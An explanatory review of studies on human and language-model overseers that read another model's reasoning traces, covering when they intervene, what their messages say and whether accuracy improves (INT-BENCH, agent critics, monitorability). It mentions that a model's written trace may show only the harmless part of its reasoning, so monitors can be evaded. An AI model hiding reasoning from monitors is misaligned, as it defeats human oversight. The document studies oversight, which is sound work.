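# Human and AI overseers of a model's reasoning: when they intervene, what they say and whether it helps

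## What an overseer of a model's reasoning sees and decides

A language model working on a hard task usually writes out its reasoning before it commits to an answer or an action. An overseer, either a person or a second language model, reads that text as it appears and can let the model continue, send it a message or stop it. Safety researchers want an overseer to catch a model that is preparing to do harm, while engineers who build agents mostly want fewer failed tasks. For both purposes, it matters a lot when the overseer steps in, what the message contains and whether the model does better afterwards. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured these things with human overseers, with model overseers and occasionally with both.

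### The reasoning trace

A model's reasoning trace is the text it writes while it works. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, gave a small model a riddle that spells out the word "rhyme" letter by letter. One clue reads "My second is in think, but not in brink." The model wrote that "think" contains an i and "brink" does not, took i as its second letter, and went on to the third. A person reading along stopped it there with the message "Brink contains an i. Try again."

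An agent is a model that acts through tools by clicking, typing or running commands, so its trace contains more than reasoning. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines the trace as a first observation followed by a series of steps. Each step includes the agent's reasoning (where the system recorded it), its action, and the resulting observation, such as a screenshot or a tool's response. In one of the paper's traces, an agent looking up a flight selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and types "SEA" there at step 4. It recognises the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens the airline's site and resumes the search.

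Either kind of trace may leave out some of what produced the answer. A model computes each new word by passing numbers through a stack of layers, and some of its reasoning can happen in those numbers without being written down. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call traces "incomplete representations" of the reasoning but still think they are well worth reading. They argue that in a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information flows from earlier layers to later ones and can return to earlier layers only through the text the model has already written. A long enough chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before therefore has to pass through the trace.

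On easy tasks the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. It may do so from habit, in which case a clean trace proves little. Even on a hard task, the reasoning it writes out may be only the harmless part. Korbak and colleagues also separate reasoning models, which developers train to work at length before answering, from ordinary models that show their steps because a prompt asks for them. An ordinary model's written steps are under the same pressure to look helpful as its other output, which is a reason to trust them less. The riddle-solver above is an ordinary model.

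Written reasoning can mislead an overseer who is looking for mistakes rather than malice, because a model can write down a wrong step and still reach the right answer, or write tidy working and reach a wrong one. An agent's trace reduces this problem somewhat, because the observations in it come from the environment. If the agent writes that it saved a file, the tool's response is separate evidence of whether it did.

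### Wait or intervene

While the model is still reasoning, the overseer sees only a prefix, the part of the trace that exists so far. Teo and colleagues, whose benchmark INT-BENCH puts language models and people in the same overseer role, formalize the decision. At each point, the overseer reads the prefix and chooses to wait or intervene. If the overseer waits, they see the next piece of the trace and choose again. An overseer who intervenes also chooses a message, which goes directly after the prefix, and the model continues from that message rather than from the prefix alone.

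INT-BENCH allows one message per problem. Other systems let the overseer intervene several times, and some also let it pause or stop the run. An intervention here means any message, redirection, pause or stop that changes how the model continues. Some experiments also give the overseer full-trace access, meaning that it reads the whole trace, including steps that an overseer of a live run could not yet see, before deciding whether and where it would have intervened.

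Messages differ in how much of the answer they give away, which is called solution leakage. The note about "brink" points out an error and leaves the rest of the work to the model. A message reading "the second letter is h, and the word is rhyme" would give the model the whole answer.

Whether an intervention was a good idea depends on what the model would have done if left alone, which no one observes in a live run. In the example below, whose counts are invented, the model alone would solve 60 of 100 problems.

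| | Overseer intervenes | Overseer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone would fail (40) | 30: the message repairs 15, and 15 stay wrong | 10 missed |
| Model alone would succeed (60) | 20 needless: 18 stay right, 2 turn wrong | 40 |

The 15 repairs are needed interventions that worked, and the 10 silent failures are missed interventions. All 20 messages in the lower row are needless because the model was on its way to a right answer. Two of them are also harmful because they turned a success into a failure.

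Three measures from Teo and colleagues summarize such a record. Intervention frequency, φ, is the share of episodes in which the overseer intervenes, here 50 out of 100, or 0.5. Splitting it by outcome is useful, because this overseer intervenes in 75% of the runs that would fail and 33% of those that would succeed. Relative timing, τ_rel, is the point of intervention as a fraction of the length of the unassisted trace. A message after 300 characters of a 1,200-character trace has a τ_rel of 0.25. Net accuracy gain, H, is calculated only over episodes with an intervention. It is the share of answers that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, which in the table is (15 − 2)/50, or 0.26.

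H does not count the 10 missed failures, so an overseer that intervenes once in a hundred runs and happens to be right scores a perfect 1. The 18 needless but harmless messages only bring H closer to zero. Multiplying H by φ gives the effect on all 100 problems, which is 0.13, since the model now solves 73 instead of 60.

Experimenters estimate what a model would have done without an overseer by running it first without help and then with it. The comparison is only approximate because models generate text with some randomness, so some answers would change between right and wrong even with no overseer. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), one unassisted agent solved 61%, 69% and 62% of the same 100 questions in three runs.

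### The break-even rule

Suppose the overseer believes that the model will fail with probability q if left alone. A message repairs a failure with probability a, and spoils a success with probability b. Without the message the chance of success is 1 − q. With it, the chance is (1 − q)(1 − b) + qa. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from intervening:

gain = qa − (1 − q)b

This is positive when q exceeds b/(a + b).

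Suppose a message repairs half of all failures (a = 0.5) and spoils one success in ten (b = 0.1), the illustrative values used to generate the table. The threshold for q is then 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. At q = 0.3, the message gains 0.15 − 0.07 = +0.08, or eight extra successes per hundred cases. At q = 0.1, the same message gains 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04, or four fewer successes per hundred, because 90% of the runs that receive it would have succeeded without it.

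The threshold depends only on the ratio of b to a. If messages spoil as often as they repair, the overseer should wait until failure is more likely than not. If they never spoil anything, the threshold is zero and the overseer should always speak. But this rule ignores the computation, and sometimes a person's time, that reading a message takes. Counting these as a loss of 0.05 successes per message raises the threshold in the example from 17% to 25%.

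The value q is the chance that the run fails if nobody steps in, which can be far lower than the chance that the trace contains a mistake. At step 4 of the flight search, the trace certainly contained a mistake, but the agent corrected it without help. Duan and colleagues call this self-recovery, and their dataset ReInBench measures how often it happens.

Vasudev and colleagues published the same inequality and tested it on agents. Their overseer, which they call a critic, was a small model that read the run and estimated the chance of failure. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or left the action in place and added a warning. Given one sample from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time, a good score on the usual measure. Yet on HotPotQA, a set of questions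 that need facts from several documents, the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to between 35% and 39% when the critic could intervene. A second agent, GLM-4.7, lost at most four percentage points under the same treatment. So b depends largely on the model that receives the intervention, and an overseer cannot infer it from how well it predicts failure.

By the same rule, intervention should help in a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, where the agent Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. Interventions repaired roughly 12% of failures and spoiled roughly 56% of successes, so the threshold was about 82%, just under the failure rate. The formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. The best method in the pilot gained 4.7 points, and the best statistically significant gain on the full set of 202 tasks was 2.8. The prediction agrees fairly well with these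 results, but the agent succeeded on only about one task in ten, so the 56% is based on only a handful of cases. Vasudev and colleagues treat the final gain as directional.

They use the rule to decide whether to use a critic at all for a given agent and type of task, so their q is an average over runs. An overseer partway through a trace needs the q for that trace, which changes as the trace gets longer.

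### What waiting buys and what it costs

A longer prefix usually gives a better estimate of q. With a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and q = 0.3, intervening at once gains 0.08, as before. In this example, the next stretch of trace looks bad one time in four, raising q to 0.9, and sound three times in four, lowering q to 0.1. Waiting, and then intervening only if that stretch looks bad, gains 0.25 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.11. Waiting gains more because the overseer no longer disturbs the runs that were going well.

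But an error can become harder to repair while the overseer waits. A model may build ten further steps on a wrong one, and an agent may send the email or delete the file. If the delay cuts the repair rate from 0.5 to 0.3, waiting gains only 0.065, and the overseer should have spoken at once. In this example, waiting is better only if the repair rate stays above about 0.37. The arithmetic is again only an illustration, but it shows why no fixed point in a trace can be the right time to intervene in every task. An agent that types into the wrong box loses a few steps, but it may be unable to take back a payment.

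On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues traced all the harm they observed to interventions in the first two steps, on runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. A single undo could lead the agent to drop a correct answer and start a pointless search, which set off further interventions. Allowing interventions only after step 5 helped slightly but did not eliminate the harm. Qwen-3-8B then solved 53% of the questions, compared with 51% with the critic at its usual setting and 57% without the critic.

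### The assistance dilemma

Researchers who study computer tutors, programs that check a student's work step by step and offer hints, use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of how to balance giving information against withholding it so that the student learns most. They treat the right balance as an open problem. Teo and colleagues apply the idea to language models, which brings in a second standard of success, whether the recipient learns. A message that gives away the solution works well if only the right answer counts, but it may defeat the purpose if the recipient is supposed to learn. A message doesn't change a model's parameters unless somebody later trains the model on the episode, so an overseer who withholds answers as a teacher would may be protecting learning that isn't happening.

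Parents face a version of the dilemma whenever a small child struggles with a shoe. Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *When Bayesians take over*, model the parent as someone who decides again every second whether to wait or take over. The child has a fixed chance of success on each attempt, which the parent cannot see. Each failed attempt costs the parent a little (w) and lowers the estimate of the child's skill. Success by the child's own effort earns R, and taking over earns a smaller reward, K. If m is the current estimate of the child's chance, the value of the situation is

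V = max{−w + mR + (1 − m)V′, K}

where V′ is the value after one more failure. The estimate m equals α/(α + β), and every failure adds one to β. A parent who starts at α = β = 2 puts the chance at one half, and after four failures at one quarter. Once waiting is worth less than K, the parent steps in.

To test the model, Shachnai and colleagues watched 60 parents whose four- and five-year-olds were putting on unfamiliar hockey clothes, which involved 11 subtasks. Half the parents had first read a note presenting dressing as a chance to learn. Parents took over more on subtasks that take children longer, and less when they rated the child as skilled or had read the note. Versions of the model without the skill estimate or without task difficulty did not reproduce this pattern. The comparison between the model and the parents' behaviour is qualitative, and the parents rated their children after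 the dressing, so the struggle they had just watched may have influenced their ratings.

The parent in this model has an easier job than an overseer. Taking over always finishes the task, so nothing corresponds to b, and a failed attempt doesn't tangle the straps further. The parent's estimate can move in only one direction, because the episode ends at the first success and a parent still watching has seen only failures. By contrast, a trace can reassure its reader as well as worry them, as the flight search would have done at step 5.

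## Language models as overseers: partial and full traces in INT-BENCH

In INT-BENCH, language models oversee another model's reasoning on 1,500 problems and decide whether to wait or intervene. In one condition the overseer receives the trace in small pieces, and in the other it receives the whole trace before deciding anything. Teo and colleagues built the benchmark to study tutoring, so they call the overseer a teacher and the overseen model a student. The student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model prompted to think step by step and write out all its reasoning. They chose it because it solves some problems and fails others in every domain, so a teacher's message could help or harm.

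The problems cover three domains, with 500 in each. The code-debugging problems come from DebugEval, introduced in *COAST* (2024), which includes bugs written by people and bugs written by GPT-4. The mathematics problems are MATH-500, a widely used test set. The brain teasers come from the puzzle website Braingle, and Teo and colleagues kept only those that the site's users rate as popular and fairly easy. Without help, the student still solved only 14.4% of the brain teasers, compared with 45.2% of the debugging problems and 70.4% of the mathematics problems, or 43% overall.

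The mathematics score may partly reflect memorization. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B, the base model behind this student, the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 21% of cases, against 4% for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size. Neither model reproduced any problems from a newer set. A student that has memorized some of the answers will fail less often than it would on new problems, so an overseer has more correct solutions to spoil by intervening.

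GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 served as overseers. Each went through every problem three times, for 18,000 episodes per condition. All four had the reference solution, which the student never saw. This made their job much easier than most real oversight, because they could compare the trace with a known answer instead of working the problem out.

The student first solves the problem alone, and a program then replays the recorded trace to the overseer. If the overseer intervenes, the program cuts the trace there and the student continues from the message. A program checks the mathematics answers, while GPT-5.2 grades the other two domains, including answers that its own messages helped produce.

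### Two views of the same trace

In the Standard condition, the overseer sees the trace 50 characters at a time, perhaps eight or nine words, and decides after each piece whether to intervene. A 1,200-character trace can involve more than twenty decisions, but the episode ends as soon as the overseer decides to intervene.

In the Oracle condition, the overseer receives the whole trace, the student's final answer and a verdict on whether that answer is correct. It decides once whether to intervene. To intervene, it quotes the five words just before the point it has chosen, and its message goes there as though the overseer had been following along.

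An Oracle overseer gets the verdict as well as the rest of the trace, and it answers one question where a Standard overseer answers many, so it is hard to attribute any change in behaviour to the trace alone. The Standard prompt also sets the goal of teaching the student to solve problems "effectively and efficiently", while the Oracle prompt says only "effectively". The mention of efficiency might reasonably lead a model to speak early.

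### How often and how early the models intervened

Standard overseers intervened in 90% of episodes, on average 18% of the way through the trace. Oracle overseers intervened in 54%, on average 56% of the way through. The student fails 57% of the problems, so Oracle overseers intervened about as often as an overseer that intervened only on failures would.

The published frequencies and the student's accuracy together give rough intervention rates by outcome. Standard overseers sent a message in about 98% of the runs that would have failed and about 78% of those that would have succeeded. Oracle overseers sent one in about 93% of failing runs and under 3% of successful ones. The extra information hardly changed how many failures the overseers addressed, but it nearly eliminated needless interventions, which fell from about 38% of all Standard interventions to about 2% of Oracle ones.

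The four models differed a lot in how often they intervened in the Standard condition. The table gives each model's intervention frequency and, in brackets, its frequency on problems the student would have solved alone.

| Overseer | Code debugging | Mathematics | Brain teasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.97 (0.95) | 1.00 (1.00) |
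| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 (0.96) | 0.81 (0.74) | 0.93 (0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.83 (0.74) | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.86 (0.26) |

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.2 barely monitored the reasoning. On debugging problems and brain teasers, they usually intervened after the first 50 characters. One brain teaser turns BEETROOT into YOURSELF a few letters at a time and asks what advice this shows. The answer is "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 intervened when the student had written only "The given sequence of words starts with" and the first six letters of BEETROOT, and had made no mistake. Its message told the student to read the first and last words aloud and spelled out what they sound like.

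Gemini 3 Flash did much better in mathematics. On average it waited until nearly halfway through the trace, and it intervened on only 13% of the problems the student was going to get right. Its overall frequency of 0.37 implies that it sent a message in about 94% of the failing runs. The same calculation gives about 89% when it had the full trace and the verdict. So a model can tell most failing runs from most successful ones while the trace is still incomplete, at least in mathematics and when it has the solution. Missing information therefore can't explain all the needless interventions by the other three models.

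It did not carry this over to code, where it interrupted 74% of the runs that were heading for a correct fix. In the Oracle condition, GPT-OSS-120B intervened in 41% of debugging episodes, although the student's fix was wrong in 55%. It therefore did not intervene in roughly a quarter of the failures, even though the prompt identified them as failures.

Teo and colleagues ran several checks on the Standard result, with GPT-5.2 as the overseer and code debugging as the domain. They changed the increment from 50 characters to 300 and then to one sentence. The intervention frequency stayed at 1.00, and the average point of intervention moved to 302 characters and then 138, so GPT-5.2 was responding to the first piece of trace whatever its size. They also tried Llama-3.1-8B, the larger Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 itself as the student. GPT-5.2 interrupted its own reasoning as readily as other models',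 after 51 characters.

The last check varied the overseer's prompt. One version added the instruction "Only intervene if truly necessary." Another told the overseer to help the student reason independently and to intervene only if absolutely necessary. With both versions, the intervention frequency stayed at 1.00 and the message still came at the first increment. The prompts also made little difference under Oracle, where frequencies ranged from 0.49 to 0.53.

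These checks show that GPT-5.2 intervenes at once on debugging problems under a range of conditions. They are little guide to the other overseers, because GPT-5.2 on code was already the most extreme case in the main run. Testing a change of wording on Gemini 3 Flash, whose frequency ranged from 0.37 to 0.86 across domains, would have been more informative. Evidence that wording can matter comes from TutorMoments, a test from the research institute Ai2 that gives a model a real tutoring session at a moment when experienced mathematics teachers saw a choice between making the problem easier and leaving more of the reasoning to the student. Models told only to "tutor well" gave too much help, and spelling out the trade-off in the prompt made a difference. However, those models were already expected to respond, whereas overseers in INT-BENCH must decide whether to intervene.

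### Whether the messages helped

In the Standard condition, 25.5% of interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse, for a net accuracy gain H of 0.20. Oracle interventions reached 0.30 and spoiled only 1.2%. Teo and colleagues conclude that models intervene more effectively with the full reasoning and the verdict, which is true of each message. But Oracle overseers intervened far less often, so the gain over all episodes, φ times H, is the fairer comparison:

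- Standard: 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18
- Oracle: 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16

By these figures, the student's accuracy rises from 43% to about 61% with Standard overseers and to about 59% with Oracle overseers.

| Per 100 problems | Standard | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 90 | 54 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 23 | 17 |
| Right answers spoiled | 5 | 1 |
| Net gain | 18 | 16 |

Per 100 problems, the Oracle overseers, which had full information, sent 36 fewer messages than the Standard overseers and spoiled about four fewer answers. They also repaired about six fewer failures, so the number of problems solved did not rise. Among failing runs that received a message, roughly 41% ended in a right answer under Standard and 32% under Oracle. A plausible reason is that Oracle messages typically arrive past the middle of the trace, when the student has already committed to a wrong line of reasoning and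 has to continue from there, while many Standard messages arrive before the student has had a chance to go wrong.

Intervening almost every time seems a sensible policy here under the break-even rule, if only right answers count. In the Standard figures, a message repaired a failure with probability a ≈ 0.41 and spoiled a success with probability b ≈ 0.14. The threshold b/(a + b) is then about 26%, well below the student's overall failure rate of 57%, so an overseer that had read nothing and knew only that average would do best to speak every time. Mathematics is the doubtful case because its failure rate is only 30%. If the computation or attention each message takes is counted as a loss of 0.05 successes, the threshold rises to about 35% and silence becomes the better default there. This is only a rough guide because it assumes that a and b are the same in every domain, which they surely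 aren't.

The Oracle figures are also less reliable than the Standard ones. Teo and colleagues could not recover a usable position from the five quoted words for 23% of Oracle interventions (2,241 of 9,695), so they dropped these from the timing and effectiveness results. Usually the quotation did not occur in the trace. In 477 cases it came from the final answer, where interventions are not allowed, and excluding those probably makes the average Oracle timing a little earlier than the overseers intended. The gain of 0.16 depends on the assumption that the dropped messages would have worked as well as the rest. If they are counted as having no effect, the gain falls to about 0.12.

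The procedure also lost Oracle interventions unevenly, keeping 83% of those on brain teasers but only about 70% of those on code and mathematics. Brain teasers make up 55% of the interventions used to calculate the Oracle H of 0.30, compared with 35% of the Standard ones, mainly because the student fails so many of them. Standard messages did best on brain teasers, with an H of 0.30, against 0.17 in code and, by subtraction, about 0.12 in mathematics. Reweighting the Standard results to match the Oracle mix of domains raises their H from 0.20 to about 0.23, so the mix of problems accounts for around a third of the difference between the conditions.

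INT-BENCH also lacks a condition in which the student continues from the cut without any message. If an overseer sent blank messages on every problem, chance changes in the answers would roughly cancel, since a second attempt is no better on average than the first. If it sent them only after failures, some wrong answers could become right by chance and no right answers could be lost, so its H would be positive. Oracle overseers intervene almost only after failures, so without this control, H overstates the effect of their messages more than it does for the Standard overseers.

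The size of this effect in INT-BENCH is unknown, but it can be substantial elsewhere. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) let models retry problems they had got wrong, up to ten attempts in all. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, accuracy rose by 20.7 points with no feedback and by 36.9 points when each student had the best available teacher, so more than half the improvement occurred without a teacher. Chance should contribute less in INT-BENCH, because a student gets only one continuation and no checker stops it at the first success.

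Even with the solution, the overseers failed to rescue most of the failing runs, and the student may be part of the reason. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a strong model wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where one existed, the worked solution. The solvers, which were considerably more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, improved for a few rounds and then stalled below the accuracy they would have reached by applying all the feedback. In most of the remaining errors, the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver did not act on it. Cupiał and colleagues likewise found that the choice of student explained much more of the variation in gains than the choice of teacher. INT-BENCH's values of H come from a single student, and its checks with other students cover only frequency and timing, so the same overseers could get quite different results with another student.

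### Messages that contain the solution

Vasudev and colleagues estimated that even perfect prediction of failure would gain their agents at most four to eight percentage points, but their critic could not describe what was wrong. The INT-BENCH overseers produced larger gains, though on different tasks and with a different recipient. They also had an answer key, so many of their messages may have worked by giving the recipient the answer.

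Teo and colleagues tested this with a variant called Stop-and-Answer. The student receives the same Standard message at the same point in the trace, but must then give its final answer without reasoning further. It should lose most of the message's benefit if the message only points it in a useful direction, but little if the message contains a solution it can copy.

In mathematics, making the student answer at once reduced H, so the student was using at least some of the messages to reason further. On brain teasers it made little difference, with an H of 0.27 when the student had to answer at once and 0.30 when it could continue. In code debugging the student did better when it had to answer at once, with an H of 0.24 compared with 0.17 when it could continue. Teo and colleagues suggest that the messages in these two domains often reveal the solution or make it easy to infer. Their separate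 classification of messages on 30 brain teasers, including messages written by people, supports this explanation.

The timing makes the suggestion more convincing. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B usually intervened after about 60 characters of a brain teaser, so a student that had to answer at once had almost no reasoning of its own to use. The message about BEETROOT shows how little reasoning the student needed. On code, a student that has just read the correct fix may abandon it if it has to keep reasoning, which would explain why stopping helped.

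This argument has a gap because Teo and colleagues did not make the student answer immediately without a message, and it might have solved some of the problems that way. In debugging, the final answer is corrected code, and writing it gives the student some room to work even when the prompt forbids further reasoning. Stop-and-Answer shows that extended reasoning after the message added little in two domains, but it doesn't measure how much of the answer each message gave away.

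Every INT-BENCH overseer had the reference solution, and the main prompts did not tell it to withhold it. Cupiał and colleagues kept such information from teachers in their main experiments because smaller models tended to leak it, and Jiang and colleagues used a filter to mask the final answer in the feedback. In INT-BENCH, an overseer improved its H by writing out the answer.

Models also behave this way when real students ask them for help. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) classified 14,637 model replies to 203 students on a university course. More than 95% of the replies either explained the material or solved the problem, the two most direct kinds of help. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) traces the habit to training. Much of the text that models learn from pairs a question with its answer, and later training rewards replies that people find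 helpful straight away. It doesn't reward a question that proves useful only several turns later. That could account for the content of INT-BENCH's messages, but it explains less well why Gemini 3 Flash, which was presumably trained in a similar way, could refrain from intervening in mathematics.

### Transfer to new problems

A message that gives away the answer might still teach the student something it can reuse. To test this, Teo and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the skill behind each of 150 problems per domain (for example, "modular arithmetic") and group the labels into broader categories. GPT-5.2 then wrote new problems that required the same skills in different settings and checked their solutions. The researchers kept 100 of the problems that passed in each domain, 300 in total.

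The student attempted each new problem in three ways: with no context, with its own unassisted attempt at the original problem and the verdict on that attempt, and with the full assisted episode, including the overseer's message and the revised answer. It could learn only from the text in its prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with no context, in percentage points.

| Context | Code debugging | Mathematics | Brain teasers |
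|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem and unassisted attempt | −3 | −1 | +3 |
| Original problem with the intervention | −4 | −2 | +4 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, and adding the intervention moved the result by only one point in any domain. The test could easily have missed a modest benefit. If one answer in five changes between two attempts at the same problem, the margin of error on 100 problems is about nine points in either direction.

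Teo and colleagues think the messages may have been too specific to the original problem to carry over, which is consistent with the messages mostly supplying an answer. But the student did not benefit from seeing a related problem and its own attempt either, and a 7-billion-parameter model may be poor at drawing a general lesson from a single example. To separate the two explanations, one would need to test whether the student can learn from a message written to teach the general method.

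## People as overseers of the same traces

Teo and colleagues also gave the overseer's role to people. They picked 30 of the brain teasers by hand and showed participants the traces that the student model had already written, so people and models read the same text. The student had solved 6 of the 30 puzzles. Brain teasers suited this purpose because following one takes little more than ordinary English. Someone who can't read code might stay silent during a debugging problem only because they can't tell how it is going. For similar reasons, the researchers left out puzzles that had several parts, used hard vocabulary or depended on outside knowledge.

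### What participants saw and did

The 50 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and earned $12 an hour. They lived in the United States, spoke fluent English and had completed at least 300 earlier studies, with an approval rate of at least 98%. Half worked in the Standard condition and half in the Oracle condition. Each person oversaw six puzzles, for a total of 150 human episodes per condition, or five per puzzle. The four models from the main experiment each oversaw all 30 puzzles three times, for a total of 360 episodes per condition.

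Participants first read instructions to imagine that they were a teacher whose goal was to help students solve brain teasers. They then did two practice puzzles and a comprehension check. In each episode, the puzzle and its solution were on the left of the screen, and participants had to confirm that they understood the solution before they could see any of the student's work. Pressing the right arrow key revealed the next 50 characters of the trace on the right. Pressing the space bar paused the trace and opened a text box for a message, so intervening took more effort than continuing. Participants who reached the end of the trace without intervening could still write a message or go on to the next puzzle.

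In the Oracle condition, participants read the whole trace, then said whether and where they would have intervened. Teo and colleagues don't mention giving participants the verdict that the models received, although they could compare the trace with the solution themselves.

At the end, participants answered questions about their teaching experience, whether they had children, whether they had used AI tools during the study and how they had decided when to intervene. The paper doesn't report the answers to the last two questions, so it's unclear how much AI tools contributed to the human messages.

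### Frequency and timing

People in the Standard condition intervened in 111 of 150 episodes (74%), with an average relative timing of 0.74, or about three quarters of the way through the student's trace. On the same puzzles, the models intervened in 339 of 360 episodes (94%), with an average timing of 0.24, or about a quarter of the way through.

The table splits the frequencies by how the student would have done alone. The figures for failing runs follow from the published counts.

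| | People, Standard | People, Oracle | Models, Standard | Models, Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, all episodes | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Frequency, student would fail | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Frequency, student would succeed | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Average relative timing | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

In the Standard condition, people were better than the models at leaving a successful student alone. But they also stayed silent in 20 of the 120 episodes where the student was heading for a wrong answer, compared with 1 of 288 for the models. Since the student failed four puzzles in five, silence was risky, and it isn't obvious that intervening less often, as people did, was the better policy.

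The models' average also obscures how much they differed. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B intervened on nearly all of the 500 brain teasers. If they did the same on the six puzzles that the student solved, they sent 36 of the 52 needless model messages. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 would then have intervened in 16 of their 36 episodes, or 44%, which is not far from the human 37%. These two still intervened much earlier than people did, with average timings of 0.36 and 0.28 across all the brain teasers.

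### How people and models responded to the full trace

When people could see the whole trace, they intervened slightly more often than in the Standard condition, and at somewhat earlier points. The language models shifted the other way, intervening much less often and much later. Teo and colleagues fitted two statistical models, one for frequency and one for timing, to measure how much these shifts differed. Each includes an interaction term, which would be zero if people and language models had shifted by the same amount.

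The timing estimate is on the same scale as τ_rel. The models moved 0.33 later and people moved 0.11 earlier, a difference of 0.44. The fitted interaction is 0.45, and the analysis gives a 95% probability that the true value is between 0.36 and 0.53 (the 95% credible interval).

The estimate for frequency is −2.60 in log odds, with an interval from −3.40 to −1.80. This means the models' odds of intervening fell about thirteenfold relative to people's, with an interval from sixfold to thirtyfold. In the raw counts, people's odds went from 111:39 to 119:31, a factor of 1.35, and the models' odds went from 339:21 to 256:104, a factor of 0.15. That is a relative fall of about ninefold. The fitted fall is larger because the analysis also allows for some puzzles attracting more messages than others. The analysis does not account for individual participants, each of whom contributed up to six decisions,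 so the intervals are probably too narrow, but the differences are large enough that their direction is hardly in doubt.

Teo and colleagues conclude that people and models respond differently to the available information. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models changed more because they learned more. A person who intervened three quarters of the way through had already read most of the trace, so the rest added little. A model that intervened a quarter of the way through still had most of the trace to see, and in the Oracle condition it also got the verdict. Under Oracle, the two groups ended up close on several measures, with average timings of 0.63 and 0.57 and the same frequency of 0.89 on failing runs.

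The small shift in people's timing also makes sense. Someone reading a live trace may notice an odd step but keep reading to see whether the student corrects it, whereas someone who has read to the end knows that it didn't and can go back to the step where the reasoning went wrong.

### When the student was going to be right

On the six puzzles that the student solved, people and models still intervened at different rates when they had the full trace. The models wrote 52 messages in 72 episodes under Standard and none under Oracle. People wrote 11 messages in 30 episodes under Standard and 12 in 30 under Oracle.

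Four of those 12 Oracle messages praised the student or confirmed the answer. In other cases, people pointed out a flawed step in the reasoning even though the student still reached the right answer. Intervention frequency counts praise as well as corrections, so it slightly overstates how often people interfered. Without the four messages of praise or confirmation, people intervened in 8 of the 30 episodes, or 27%.

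A comment on a flawed step still counts as a needless intervention here if the final answer is correct. Whether the comment is useful depends on the overseer's purpose. A teacher has good reason to point out the flaw, since a student who reached the right answer by a bad argument may get the next one wrong. The Oracle models, which were told that the answer was correct, never commented on such flaws.

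Teo and colleagues suggest that people were using richer teaching cues than whether the answer was correct. That is plausible, but the evidence is a dozen messages about six puzzles. Some participants may have sent a message only because they felt that someone playing a teacher should say something.

### Teaching experience and parenthood

Parents and teachers often have to decide whether to step in, so they may oversee a model differently from other people. Shachnai and colleagues, who studied parents helping children into hockey clothes, argue that whether parents take over depends largely on how they judge the situation, and that a fixed parenting style explains only part of it. INT-BENCH offers a rough check on whether experience as a parent or teacher matters when people oversee a language model.

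Teo and colleagues found no reliable effect of teaching experience or parenthood on how often or how late participants intervened. Of the 50 participants, 22 had some teaching experience and 29 were parents or guardians. The researchers compared the groups with a test that ranks participants on each measure. The p-values for teaching experience were 0.77 for frequency and 0.09 for timing, and those for parenthood were 0.21 and 0.64. All four are above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

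The authors take this as a sign that the human results hold across backgrounds. But the groups were so small that the test could have missed a moderate difference, and the difference in timing was fairly close to significant. Only 13 participants had taught for more than a year, so the study provides little evidence about how experienced teachers would have handled the same traces.

Experienced teachers don't always agree on when to make a student's work easier. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, which introduces TutorMoments, Zhang, Ross and colleagues had several mathematics teachers judge the same moments from real tutoring sessions. Where more than one teacher commented on whether a moment called for making the work easier, all of them agreed in 68% of cases. The human tutors in these sessions also sometimes helped too much. One tutor walked a student through every step of a problem after the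 student had said they could do it alone.

### What the messages did

To compare the messages, Teo and colleagues had GPT-5.2 describe each one, group the descriptions into categories and then assign every message to a category. It did this twice, once for what the message did for the student and once for how much of the solution it revealed. Some of the messages were GPT-5.2's own, and the paper doesn't report that people checked the labels. The broad differences below are large enough to hold despite a fair number of labelling errors, but gaps of a few percentage points may not be.

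Humans most often used their messages to steer the student away from an unproductive path, in 30% of messages under Standard and 25% under Oracle. Oracle models also did this most often, in 35% of their messages. Standard models did it in 21% of theirs and offered a different way of looking at the problem slightly more often, in 25%.

Human and model messages differed more in how often they corrected local errors, meaning particular mistakes in the student's work. Under Standard, 16% of human messages did this, compared with only 3% of model messages. The message to the riddle-solver about the i in "brink" fits this category. It leaves the student to choose between t and h, the two letters of "think" that "brink" lacks.

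The models' figure is low mostly because they spoke early, and an overseer can't correct a mistake the student hasn't made yet. Once the models had the full trace, they corrected local errors in 10.5% of their messages, compared with 10.1% for people.

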